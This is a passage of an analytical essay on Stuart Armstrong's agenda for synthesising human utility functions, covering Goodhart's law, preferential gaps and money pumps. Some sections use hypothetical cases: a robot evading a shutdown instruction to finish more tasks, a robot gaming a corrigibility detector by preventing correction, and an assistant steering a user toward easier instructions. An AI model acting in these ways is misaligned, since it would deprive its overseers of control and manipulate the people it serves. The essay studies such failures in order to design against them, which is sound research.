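Armstrong asks only for an adequate utility function, meaning one that is good enough and avoids disasters. It need not be the best possible or the only correct one. He warns that seeking elegance could be dangerous, because a designer might sacrifice some of a person's real preferences to get a tidier result.

Wei Dai asked how the procedure would treat someone like Will MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong expected that MacAskill would see why someone had built the function that way, but would complain that parts of it were ad hoc and did not fit together as he would like. That result is adequate by Armstrong's standard.

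### Construction and discovery

Armstrong constructs the utility function from the start, using a few choices that he admits are arbitrary. He does not try to discover one right function, as some moral theories would, because he thinks none of them provides a workable method of finding it, and that treating the synthesis as a discovery without such a method would be highly dangerous.

Steiner thought the agenda relied too much on parts designed by hand. He cited Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods using large amounts of computation have usually beaten methods built on human insight. He compared planning the synthesis now to designing a dam before learning how water and steel behave. When the Future of Life Institute raised Sutton's essay, Armstrong answered that its lesson applies where people can recognise success. A programmer building an image classifier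 can try a strong and a weak preference for simple rules and keep whichever labels more images correctly. With Ruth's values, "there is no ideal outcome to compare with". Armstrong therefore sets a weak preference for simplicity by hand, so that the procedure doesn't simplify away things she cares about. His answer explains why more data can't replace such choices, but it also means that no data could show he had chosen badly.

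Armstrong rejects reflective equilibrium as a target for a similar reason. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by revising her preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. Someone who is indifferent to everything has already reached it, so the test favours simple values. Armstrong also imagines a man who wants to be more compassionate and repeatedly hands control to a more compassionate version of himself. One version values insects as much as people. A later one values rocks as much as people, and removes the people because they damage mountains. Armstrong would give an idealised self a say only if each step also had to satisfy the original person.

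Dai objected that constructing values assumes there are no moral facts to get wrong. Suppose that, in fact, only total pleasure minus pain matters. A future built from people's actual preferences might devote only a small fraction of its resources to increasing that total, which Dai would call a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions to the procedure, which he saw as a small shift among adequate outcomes. But the shift is small only if following the true theory would change little. If the theory in Dai's example is true, an outcome that Armstrong calls adequate could lose nearly everything of value.

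### Preferences inside a model

Steiner went further than Armstrong, arguing that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under a simplified description. U_H therefore exists in the AI's model of Ruth, not in Ruth herself. Once designers have chosen how to model her and how to learn values from the model, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against. The task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising the function rather than learning it.

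On this view, the choice of model matters a great deal and can't be based on predictive accuracy alone. Steiner expected that an AI looking for his values in its most predictive model would find strange ones, such as a wish to emit carbon dioxide. He thought the AI might need a separate model in which everyday human concepts are simple, even if that model predicts the world less well.

A commenter disagreed, pointing out that his own values include biological ones, such as keeping his body healthy. Steiner answered that "healthy" is still an abstract description. Today it covers much the same outcomes as a list of how each organ should work, but the two could cover different outcomes later. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse.

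The same commenter proposed a test in which the AI would find every reasonable way of generalising a person's values, invent cases where these generalisations disagree, and ask her about those cases until few candidates remained. Steiner doubted that people's answers about distant futures were reliable enough for this, since people contradict themselves and spend little time on such questions. Ruth's answers could still expose a bad function, for example if it ranked a world of total loneliness first and she recoiled. But her approval would show only that she had found no fault in the cases she saw.

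### What the result keeps and what it drops

The procedure corrects false beliefs. Suppose Ruth wants to go out with a colleague because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The procedure records her wishes for happiness and respect, and if she is wrong about the colleague, the AI steers her away from him. If she wants trees protected because she believes they can think, the procedure records a conditional preference that trees be protected if they could think.

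The synthesis does not correct bad values, so a selfish or bigoted person gets a utility function that reflects those values. But it is hard to tell bad values from factual errors. A man may dislike foreigners because he believes they commit most of the crime in his town, or he may believe this because he dislikes them. Correcting the belief would remove the hostility in the first case but not in the second, so an investigator would need to know which came first.

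Armstrong would deal with some bad values later, when somebody adds up the utility functions of different people. He leaves that step outside the agenda but suggests first removing anti-altruistic preferences, meaning wishes that other people suffer. Selfish preferences can stay, because they only compete for resources. He told the Future of Life Institute that enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess is fine, but wanting someone lowered slowly into boiling acid is not. The boundary between selfish and anti-altruistic preferences is unclear, since wanting high status is hard to separate from wanting others to have low status. He would also move altruistic wishes into the common function and give each person's remaining wishes extra weight, so that people don't lose influence by caring about others.

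The function also describes Ruth at a single point in time. Averaging over a longer period would make it depend less on her passing urges, but would leave more room for drift and manipulation. Armstrong said in the interview that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and that other possible future selves are saints. He can only use the standards he holds now to decide which of them to listen to.

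Many people want to keep growing morally, and a fixed utility function leaves limited room for that. Ruth could still gain skills and learn facts, and some factual learning resembles moral learning. For example, if she supports whichever political system makes people flourish, evidence could change her politics without changing her values. Armstrong considered moving her values gradually along a planned path towards less selfishness, but felt this was a cheat because the destination is already known. Real openness would mean letting some values change within set limits and accepting a loss of efficiency. He treats the wish for growth as a preference about the outcome, and thinks designers need to build it into the procedure.

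### The argument that disasters are avoided

U_H depends on millions of answers to questions that nobody will ask, so an AI could compute only an approximation, which can be called V_H. Armstrong accepts that V_H might differ greatly from U_H by most formal measures. He argues that it would still avoid disasters, on these premises:

1. The synthesis uses all of a person's preferences, including general ones such as "don't kill everyone".
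2. If people can see that an outcome is incompatible with a proper synthesis, a very intelligent AI can see it too.
3. People would be able to recognise any disastrous outcome as a disaster.

Armstrong's example is an AI that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact is sometimes painful. Anybody can see that most people's preferences don't support total loneliness, so a capable AI would see it too. The AI would therefore avoid such outcomes even if it got many details wrong, and the world it produced would rank highly by U_H. He advises caution with arguments like this.

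The general preferences are meant to correct bad extrapolations. Suppose the procedure combines Ruth's views on pain, autonomy and personal growth, and wrongly gives a world without people a score of 6 because nobody in it suffers. If her preference against killing everyone subtracts 20, that world scores −14 and the AI avoids it. But if a poor choice of normalisation reduced the penalty to 5, the world would score 1. The preference also has to apply to the world being scored. A world where everybody lies unconscious for ever involves no killing, so other preferences would have to exclude it.

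Another reason for Armstrong's optimism is that the future could contain enormous resources. Most preferences gain less from each extra unit, so satisfying a minor preference would eventually take fewer resources than adding to a major one. Even opposed preferences can often coexist. For instance, people who value honesty can allow deception in games and at masked balls. This helps with preferences that compete for resources, but not with preferences that the procedure has left out or gotten wrong.

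The premise about recognition excludes what Armstrong calls an indescribable hellworld, a world that is terrible for people in a way nobody could explain to them. He has argued that such a world is unlikely to exist and that little would push an AI towards one. He is less confident about his own method, and wrote that his greatest fear was that it would turn out to be a series of patches he stopped adding when he could think of no more problems.

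U_H could be a disaster even though it is built from Ruth's own preferences. Armstrong argues that this is possible because some preferences concern the outcome as a whole and no longer serve their purpose if the procedure adds them into the sum like any others. One is the fear of a "siren world", which looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible to live in. Designers could turn a few such concerns into criteria and check the finished function against them. They could also appoint a "Last Judge" to inspect the result before anyone acts on it. This makes sense if errors would do more harm than perfection would do good, but a siren world could pass the inspection.

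### Where the AI's intelligence comes in

Dai found the appeal to the AI's intelligence puzzling. As he understood the plan, designers would build a synthesis procedure, run it, and give the resulting function to a separate AI. The AI's ability to recognise a mistake would not help then, because the mistake would already be in its goal.

Armstrong replied that he had been describing the value of approximating the ideal. The AI would receive a definition of U_H, rather than a finished function, and use its intelligence to work out what the definition implies. Dai then asked how anyone could tell an AI to do that. Armstrong proposed giving it a grounding for the symbols, the definition, and a set of valid ways to approximate it, much as a program might approximate a very complex statistical calculation. When Dai asked why anyone should trust the definition, Armstrong pointed to the rest of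 the agenda and said that both questions needed more research.

This answers the objection for errors of calculation but not for errors in the definition. Suppose the definition lets a confident meta-preference delete Ruth's fear of strangers, and with it her only reason to lock the door. A brilliant AI would apply the definition correctly and leave the door unlocked. It might predict that she would be horrified, but that would change its action only if the definition counted her horror.

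### Maximising an approximation

Even with a good definition of V_H, pursuing it very hard might be dangerous. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues studied this for learning systems, where optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point worsens performance on the true goal.

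A small model in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this can happen. A world has x units of happiness and y units of beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is x + y, but the optimiser measures only happiness. If it starts with 3 units of each, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 units of each, true value rises from 4 to about 4.25.

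Neth generalises the example with a theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses up resources and the optimiser reaches a maximum of its measure, then every feature the measure leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Neth adds that this is worse than doing nothing if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. A V_H that left out Ruth's privacy would meet this condition if she would rather keep her present life than have any life without privacy. The theorem does not cover a V_H that includes everything she values but gets some weights slightly wrong. Armstrong's insistence on using all her preferences is therefore a real protection, provided the approximation keeps them all.

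Armstrong thinks an AI can also protect her by accounting for its uncertainty. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent has 1,000 units of resources to divide among 1,005 variables, and investing 200 units in one raises it to about 14. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other thousand, but not which 100. If it maximises the average of the five known variables, it ignores the rest. If it maximises the expected average over all 105 that matter, it spreads its resources. When all the variables are equally easy to raise, it raises each known variable to about 8 and each of the others to about 0.8.

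But some variables may be much harder to raise than others, and the agent then leaves these close to zero. Armstrong therefore sets the utility equal to the lowest of the 105 variables, since losing any one of them could be very bad. Once about 40 of the thousand are hard to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all the variables together. It still maximises expected utility, but behaves much more cautiously.

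Armstrong points out that the example depends on somebody having listed all thousand variables and knowing that more of each is better. The result is also cautious because the example takes the minimum, whereas the agenda normally adds up preferences about the world and uses a smoothed minimum only for identity preferences. Protecting the world in the same way would require a different rule for combining preferences about it.

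Abram Demski challenged Armstrong's approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asked why a weighted mixture of slightly wrong functions would be safe to maximise if a single slightly wrong function is not. The mixture is also slightly wrong. The weights determine how the AI trades one function off against another, but they don't guarantee any function a minimum score. Suppose the function that captures Ruth's true values has a weight of 0.4 and a rival has 0.6. A world that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on the rival gets 0.6 overall. A world that scores 1 on the true function and 0.3 on the rival gets 0.58, so the AI chooses the first world, which is worthless to her.

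Demski also argued that guarantees for this kind of reasoning usually assume that one of the AI's hypotheses is exactly right. Armstrong replied that his method satisfies this assumption by definition, because the right function is whatever the construction produces. The set of candidates would have to be large enough to include it. He added that an AI sacrifices the true function completely only if that function's value falls steadily as resources move elsewhere. If the value falls steeply when some key variable runs short, the AI has a strong reason to keep that variable from running low. Demski accepted that such assumptions might help and suggested that candidates learned from the same data would often agree, but he doubted that this was quite enough.

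Armstrong's reply shows that a right answer exists once the designers have fixed the procedure, but not that an AI could assign sensible probabilities to the candidates. *Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023) describes the same problem for agents in general. An agent with ideal beliefs would choose as well as its knowledge allowed, but good starting probabilities are hard to specify, exact calculation may be impossible, and the actions that look best are usually very different from those the designers have data on.

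### Evidence from learned rewards

Work on training language models has made parts of this dispute more precise. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a limit on how well any method can do when it learns a reward from existing data. For every learner, some permitted true reward forces regret of the order of

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N)

Here ε is the average squared error of the best available candidate reward, F is the set of candidates, N is the number of observations and R_max is the highest possible reward. C grows when the data cover the relevant choices poorly. Collecting more data shrinks the second term but leaves √(Cε) unchanged. If the candidates include the true reward, as Armstrong says his do by definition, ε is zero and √(Cε) disappears. If a practical system can represent Ruth's function only roughly, asking her more questions will not remove the error. The bound describes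 a worst case, and an ordinary person's values might be much easier to learn.

Other results favour caution over simple averaging. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. It derives a single effective reward from a range of possible ones. The pessimistic version is

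−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and a smaller β means more caution. Let β be 1, and suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. One action scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, while another scores 4 on both. A plain average prefers the first action, by 5 to 4. The pessimistic formula gives it only about 0.7, so the safe action wins. It would also reverse the choice in Demski's problem if β were low enough.

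*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. It proves that pessimism improves the selection, but in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language. Together, these results suggest that representing uncertainty helps most when the AI also avoids actions that any plausible candidate rates very badly. Neither a pessimistic formula nor Armstrong's minimum can protect a value that is missing from every candidate. A pessimistic AI will also turn down some futures that Ruth would have loved, because it avoids every doubtful option.

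### When the person rejects the result

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his two biggest conceptual worries were moral growth and people's reluctance to accept values that a machine assigns them. He expects this reluctance to be strongest once people explore the function and find its less intuitive parts. He considers it perfectly reasonable, but it undermines any attempt to satisfy it, since "the best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used".

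Armstrong's idea of subtly shifting Ruth's preferences towards a safe function was meant to offset this reluctance, which could otherwise keep the function unstable. The reader who objected would have let her change the function instead, which fits the idea of adequacy better. If many functions are good enough and none is uniquely correct, the designers can't say Ruth is mistaken to prefer a similar one, and moving to it should do little harm. They would need to step in only if her change threatened a disaster. Manipulation would also spoil one of the few available tests, because Ruth's approval wouldn't show that the function suited her if the AI had shaped her preferences to match it.

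### What the designers decide for her

Designers also have preferences about the outcome. Under the agenda, they should keep these separate from Ruth's. They can either let her views on the procedure change its settings automatically or knowingly overrule her. Armstrong thinks some overruling may be inevitable, because most people have never thought much about how to combine preferences.

He tries to build in only the distinctions he considers vital, such as those between world and identity preferences and between preferences and meta-preferences. The procedure does not separate moral preferences from others unless the person does. He compares his role to starting a racing car's design with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then leaving an AI to finish it. The AI may replace much of the design, but he hopes a sensible start will make a good result more likely.

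Ruth's meta-preferences can alter many of these starting points, but only as far as the designers allow. The designers choose how much weight her meta-preferences need to change the method, how long a period of her life to examine and how heavily to discount her views on extreme situations. They also choose the criteria for the final check. If they reject a function because it leaves no room for moral growth, they are applying their own ideal, even though Ruth may be content with the values she has.

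## Whether the result should be a utility function

The designers also choose what kind of object the procedure produces. Armstrong chose a utility function, although he thinks human preferences are very far from having that form. He says he chose it because a utility function tends to survive when an AI modifies itself and is easy to move from one agent or situation to another, not because he especially admires utility functions or wants mathematical elegance.

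### Stability and portability

An AI that can rewrite itself has to judge each proposed change by the goals it already has. If it maximises U_H, a version of itself with different goals would usually achieve less by the standard of U_H, so it has a reason to keep the goals it has. Armstrong's argument from stability has roughly these premises:

1. Human preferences are likely to become stable and unchanging in the near future.
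2. A synthesis that is not a utility function would probably keep changing until it reached a stable form, and chance would largely determine which one.
3. A utility function is much more likely to be stable from the start.
4. It is better for a person's present preferences to determine the stable form than for chance to do so.

He concludes that designers should aim for a utility function now. He gives no evidence for the first premise and qualifies it, since he wants to leave some room for moral growth. The second premise needs a reason why an agent without a utility function would change. If its preferences are circular, it may notice that they make it worse off and rewrite them. If it lacks a preference between two outcomes, it needs some other reason to create one.

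The argument from portability is that a list of what Ruth does at each street corner in her own city is useless in another city, while a ranking of worlds by danger and lost time still applies there. This is a reason to use goals that rank outcomes instead of rules that prescribe actions. But a ranking with gaps is just as portable, so the argument gives little reason to require a number for every world.

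### Two careers and a small pay rise

Suppose Ruth has two job offers at the same salary, one as a nurse and one restoring old furniture. She has thought about them for months and prefers neither. The hospital then raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers the new nursing offer to the old one, but she still cannot rank it against the restoration job.

If she had valued the two careers equally, the £500 would have decided her choice, just as an extra dollar decides a choice between two pots of ten dollars. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses this test to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor values them equally. In his example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still not prefer the egg when a dollar is added to it.

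A utility function cannot represent a gap in Ruth's preferences. Suppose it gives nursing 5 and nursing with the rise 5.1. Whatever number restoration gets will differ from at least one of these, so the function will always contain at least one preference that Ruth doesn't have. It also adds an exact threshold that her preferences lack. If restoration gets 5.06 and each pound adds the same amount, a rise of £300 makes the careers equal and a rise of £301 makes nursing better.

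Armstrong's procedure would calculate the number by normalising and weighting Ruth's wishes to help people and to make things. Normalisation rules can differ enough to reverse a choice, so the career that U_H favours might depend on which rule the designers picked.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why she can't rank the careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies gaps by whether a person could resolve them. A gap may have exactly one resolution, which she would reach with more knowledge or reflection. It may have several, with nothing yet determining which she will reach. Or it may have none, because she has no common basis for comparing the alternatives, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

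If Ruth doesn't know how much she would enjoy restoring furniture, an AI can reasonably estimate the missing number. If she could decide either way, the AI partly makes the decision for her by choosing a number. If no resolution exists, the number is false. In all three cases, she would answer a short question with "I can't say."

Armstrong could reply that both careers are good for her, so a function that favours either one is adequate. He could add that her wish to choose her own career is itself a preference, which should stop the AI from pushing her towards nursing. This works if the procedure has found that wish and given it enough weight.

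### Can someone exploit the gap?

The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent is willing to make but that leaves it worse off. Suppose Ruth holds the offer of nursing with the rise, and a recruiter offers to exchange it for the restoration job. She prefers neither job to the other, so she may accept. For the same reason, she may then accept his offer to exchange restoration for nursing without the rise. She would have lost £500 a year, even though she knew from the start which trades he would offer.

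Thornley points out that her preferences allow these choices but don't require them. She can avoid the loss by making it a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up nursing with the rise, she would refuse nursing without it and keep the restoration job.

Thornley also argues that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X, and the rule now forbids P because she likes it less than X. That leaves her only Q, which she likes less than P and therefore, by transitivity, less than X. She would have foreseen this and kept X.

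Cyclic preferences are harder to defend. Take Ruth's circular preferences about evenings out (cinema over theatre, theatre over concert, concert over cinema), and suppose she has a cinema ticket. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a series of offers that works even on someone who looks ahead. Applied to Ruth, it goes as follows:

- She can pay a small fee to keep her cinema ticket and end the matter.
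- If she refuses, she can exchange the ticket for a theatre ticket.
- If she refuses again, she can exchange it for a concert ticket.

She knows she would accept the concert ticket if she reached that offer, so the theatre offer is a choice between the theatre and the concert, and she would take the theatre. The opening offer is then a choice between the theatre and the cinema minus a small fee, so she pays the fee. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept her ticket without paying. Thornley's rule would make her do that, but it would force her to act against her preferences, because after refusing the theatre ticket she would also have to refuse the concert ticket, although she prefers a concert to the cinema. His argument that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences assumes that those preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to her.

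Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump against gaps as well. His argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this principle, since Ruth refuses nursing without the rise because of an offer that is no longer open. Someone who faced the same two jobs without her history could take either. The principle seems no more obvious than the claim that Ruth is allowed to have no preference between two careers, though people who find it obvious will see her rule as an irrational attachment to the past. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory. Designers can also build the rule into an AI, whether or not philosophers agree that rationality permits it.

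A reader of Thornley's post pointed out a drawback of the rule. To an observer, an agent that follows it seems to assign equal value to whichever options it compared first. If Ruth turns down nursing with the rise in favour of restoration, she will afterwards refuse nursing without it. If she had turned down only nursing without the rise, she could still accept that job later. Whoever controls the order of the offers therefore has some influence over her later choices.

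*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* raises a more serious problem. It argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps must violate transitivity if it accepts the Never Worse Principle, under which one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. If that is right, one of the assumptions in Thornley's proof fails, and the agent becomes vulnerable to the stronger kind of money pump.

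The exploitation argument therefore gives designers a good reason to remove cycles from preferences, but a much weaker reason to fill gaps in them. The stability argument is weaker too, because an agent that can protect itself from loss has less reason to rewrite its incomplete preferences.

### Utility functions as a model of people

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences. It cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. A person may be unable to weigh some values against each other, and the paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

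They also object that a preference contains too little information. It records that one option is better but not why, and the reasons would show how a person's preferences extend to new situations. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several concepts, such as helpfulness or beauty, then weighs the evaluations against each other, and then decides. The weighing may fail for some pairs, and the model leaves those pairs unranked.

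This is similar to Armstrong's procedure. His partial preferences resemble the separate evaluations, and his normalisation and weights do the weighing, but his weighing always produces an answer. He already accepts that human preferences don't form a utility function, so the descriptive criticism alone doesn't refute him. The disagreement is over whether an AI should preserve a gap it finds in someone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give faithfulness as a reason to preserve it. Otherwise, an AI might wrongly class particular careers as best and manipulate people into them.

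Some of their other objections apply less well to U_H. Standard reward functions add up a score for each moment, so they can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Armstrong avoids this by letting U_H depend on the whole history of the world. But a function of whole histories may be impossible to maximise with realistic computing power, which is another of their objections. They acknowledge that their own position faces a difficulty too, because any replacement for a utility function also has to be compact. A complete list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in new situations.

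### Uncertainty, gaps and absolute priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon made a related case on safety grounds in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025). They model a robot that learns a person's utilities from her choices and can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to her.

The argument for uncertainty is that if a person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has no doubt about her utilities, deferring to her is never its best option, because it expects to choose better than she would. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that used a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

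The argument for allowing incomplete preferences is that people forced to choose between options they can't rank may choose inconsistently. Suppose nursing scores 8 for helping people and 2 for making things, while restoration scores 3 and 7. If Ruth has to pick one, she may give helping people a weight of 55% on one day and 45% on another. Nursing wins by 5.3 to 4.8 on the first day, and restoration wins by 5.2 to 4.7 on the second. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her reversal as an error, and if it is confident of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't rank the options. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the robot's other options. This guarantee is modest, because the robot may still choose another option.

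Their last requirement concerns priorities. A utility is Archimedean if enough of a small good can always outweigh a large one. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down, and each task it completes is worth 10. If it can complete eleven more tasks by evading the instruction, evading is worth 110 and obeying is worth only 100. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7 and the robot can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

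Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, a list of scores that the robot compares in order, looking at a later score only when the earlier ones tie. With obedience first and tasks second, (1, 3) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 7) beats (1, 3). Whether an action is obedient depends on what the person has asked for, so the robot has no reason to cause its own shutdown either.

The word "requires" in their title depends on their assumptions. If designers could limit the total value of the tasks, a finite bonus larger than that limit would be enough. Absolute priorities are also hard to apply to vaguer values. As they note, a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey risks a fatal accident. If Ruth's promises came first in U_H, the same problem would arise whenever leaving home slightly increased the chance of breaking one.

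### Goals about how an agent decides

One reader of Armstrong's agenda agreed that designers need a formal synthesis process and that it could produce a utility function, but doubted that a utility function was the right type of object. In his example, a designer wants a robot to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, and has a detector that scores agents for corrigibility by examining how they make decisions. A utility function scores states of the world, so the designer has to translate each state into a description of the robot's decision process, score that description, and turn the score into a utility. The robot then has to work backwards, predicting which states its decision process will produce.

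Each translation can introduce errors, and a very capable robot may exploit connections that the designer overlooked. For example, it might score well by ensuring that nobody ever tries to correct it. The reader acknowledged that the detour through states of the world might keep a goal stable as an agent becomes more intelligent, and might be the only way to do so. He also worried that a proper theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about might have to abandon utility functions.

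Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using gaps for a similar purpose. An assistant that maximises one total score across all its tasks has a reason to persuade Ruth to give it easier instructions. They propose giving the assistant complete preferences within any fixed sequence of instructions but none between different sequences, so that it would work hard at each task without trying to influence what she asks for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

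### What the procedure could produce instead

Suppose Ruth has four job offers, and the procedure scores them separately for helping people and for making things. A pay rise slightly increases both scores for nursing.

| Job | Helping people | Making things |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing, with the rise | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Furniture restoration | 3 | 7 |
| Teaching woodwork | 5 | 5 |
| Call centre | 2 | 1 |

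A **vector** keeps both scores and ranks one job above another only if the first is at least as good on both and better on one. This eliminates the call centre and leaves the other three unranked. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a rule that keeps only the options that are best on at least one score. That rule also eliminates teaching woodwork, which would be a mistake if Ruth likes compromises.

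With a **set of utility functions**, the AI can rank some pairs of options that it can't rank with a vector. Suppose Ruth is sure that helping people deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. Each weight in that range gives a complete utility function, and the AI ranks one job above another only if all these functions agree. If she also had an offer of ambulance work, with scores of 8.5 and 1, the AI would rank nursing above it using the set, but not using the vector. The set could also include a function for each reasonable normalisation rule, so the designers would not have to pick one.

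A **partial ordering** stores only rankings, such as nursing above the call centre. It adds the least to the person's own preferences, but it doesn't include how strong they are, so it can't show when a small loss in one respect is worth a large gain in another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving each option an interval instead of a number. If one option beats another only when their intervals don't overlap, nursing with the rise might not beat nursing without it.

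Any of these changes would leave most of Armstrong's procedure intact. An investigator would still have to find Ruth's partial preferences, work out what they refer to and extend them to new situations. Fitting would still have to remove cycles, but it could leave unconnected groups of worlds unranked relative to each other instead of giving them the same average. A set of functions would preserve the most of the procedure, because normalisation, meta-preferences and the smoothed minimum all work within each function. A vector doesn't need a common unit, but it has no weights for a meta-preference to raise or lower. A partial ordering would remove the weighted sum and therefore most of what meta-preferences do.

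The set would also need protection against drift. Designers could allow a change to the AI's goals only if it scored higher under every function in the set, so that the AI couldn't discard one of them. The same rule would be too strict for everyday decisions. An AI that applied it to each change without looking ahead would refuse to exchange nursing for restoration, even if the next offer was nursing at a higher salary. For Ruth's careers, the AI could instead rule out the call centre, explain how the other three jobs differ and let her choose.

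## What has been implemented and tested

Producing a set of utility functions requires the same input as producing one: Ruth's partial preferences, their weights and what her symbols refer to. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the whole procedure on a person. A full run would need a reliable way to select and extend the concepts behind a person's values. In his 2026 writings, Armstrong still only hopes to find one, which also suggests that nobody has done a full run.

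Stuart Armstrong wrote in 2019 that most of the posts behind his agenda were stubs that hinted at a solution, and he did not claim to have working parts. He wanted to find out whether any step was impossible before anyone worked out the details, so he preferred a rough idea for every step to exact methods for a few. Making the ideas rigorous, coding them and experimenting with them would come later. According to the Future of Life Institute in September 2019, people supply the assumptions, definitions, learning method and synthesis process, and the AI does most of the inferring.

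### The stages compared

| Stage | Definition | Worked example | Running code | Test on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partial preferences | Several versions | Invented cases | Only for an idealised computer | Surveys of composite preferences |
| Symbol grounding | A test based on prediction | Thermostat, guard, robot | For simple images and a video game | Only a choice between two ready-made goals |
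| Grouping | None that tells a new reason from a rephrased one | Assumed in the robot example | General clustering algorithms | None known |
| Fitting to one scale | Least squares | Yes | Yes | Film ratings from many people |
| Normalisation | Several rival rules | Yes | Simple arithmetic | None known |
| Meta-preferences | A rule for changing weights | Yes | Only for an idealised computer, with another rule | A survey about which values are wiser |
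| Identity preferences | The smoothed minimum | Two invented robots | None known | None known |
| Checking the result | A few criteria | None | None known | None known |

Fitting is the most developed stage because statisticians needed it for other purposes. The stages that supply its data are much less developed, and a good fit to the wrong comparisons would not help Ruth.

A programmer would also need to know what the synthesised utility function takes as input. One reader asked Armstrong which states of the world it would cover, how he would model them, and whether they would include the AI's own internal state. Other designs might let an AI work out its model of the world as it goes along, but the reader doubted that this one could, because its utility function is fixed from the start.

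When another reader offered to help and asked for a list of open problems, Armstrong suggested improving and generalizing the ideas behind his invented sorting robot.

### Ten Star Wars films

Armstrong has carried out one synthesis on a real person, himself. He ranked ten *Star Wars* films and then compared his process with his agenda. He put *The Empire Strikes Back* first, followed by *Return of the Jedi*, which he rated at least as good as *The Last Jedi*. *Rogue One* was next, then *A New Hope* and *The Rise of Skywalker* (tied), then *The Force Awakens* and *Revenge of the Sith*. *Attack of the Clones* was well below these, and *The Phantom Menace* was far below all the others.

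He did not have this order in mind beforehand. He began with a few comparisons he was sure of, such as *A New Hope* against *The Force Awakens*, which he considers essentially the same film. For other pairs he used whatever criteria seemed relevant. He saw *The Last Jedi* as a sprawling mess with some of the most beautiful scenes in the series, and *A New Hope* as a tightly scripted adventure with little depth. *Rogue One* could have ranked almost anywhere. It would have ranked higher if he had given more weight to its exciting story or its depiction of the cost of war, and lower if he had given more weight to its characters' emotional development.

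He expected the top and bottom of the list to be stable. A film that beats another on nearly every criterion will rank above it whichever criteria he thinks of, so his mood mainly affects the order of films in the middle.

Once he had a rough order, he compared more pairs and removed the cycles. He used the tie, and the "at least as good as" sign between *Return of the Jedi* and *The Last Jedi*, mainly because he had placed each film relative to the rest but could not compare the two films in each pair with each other. He therefore recorded two preferential gaps as equality or near-equality.

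*Revenge of the Sith* ranked lower than he had hoped. He thought it was a decent film, but it lost every direct comparison with a film from outside its trilogy.

Armstrong found three things in this process that he thought might be meta-preferences: not wanting circular preferences, preferring criteria he could defend, and wanting to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The wish for defensible criteria had influenced him more or less subconsciously. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker*, but felt he could not justify ranking it above *A New Hope* to himself or others. The wish to defend *Revenge of the Sith* looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement.

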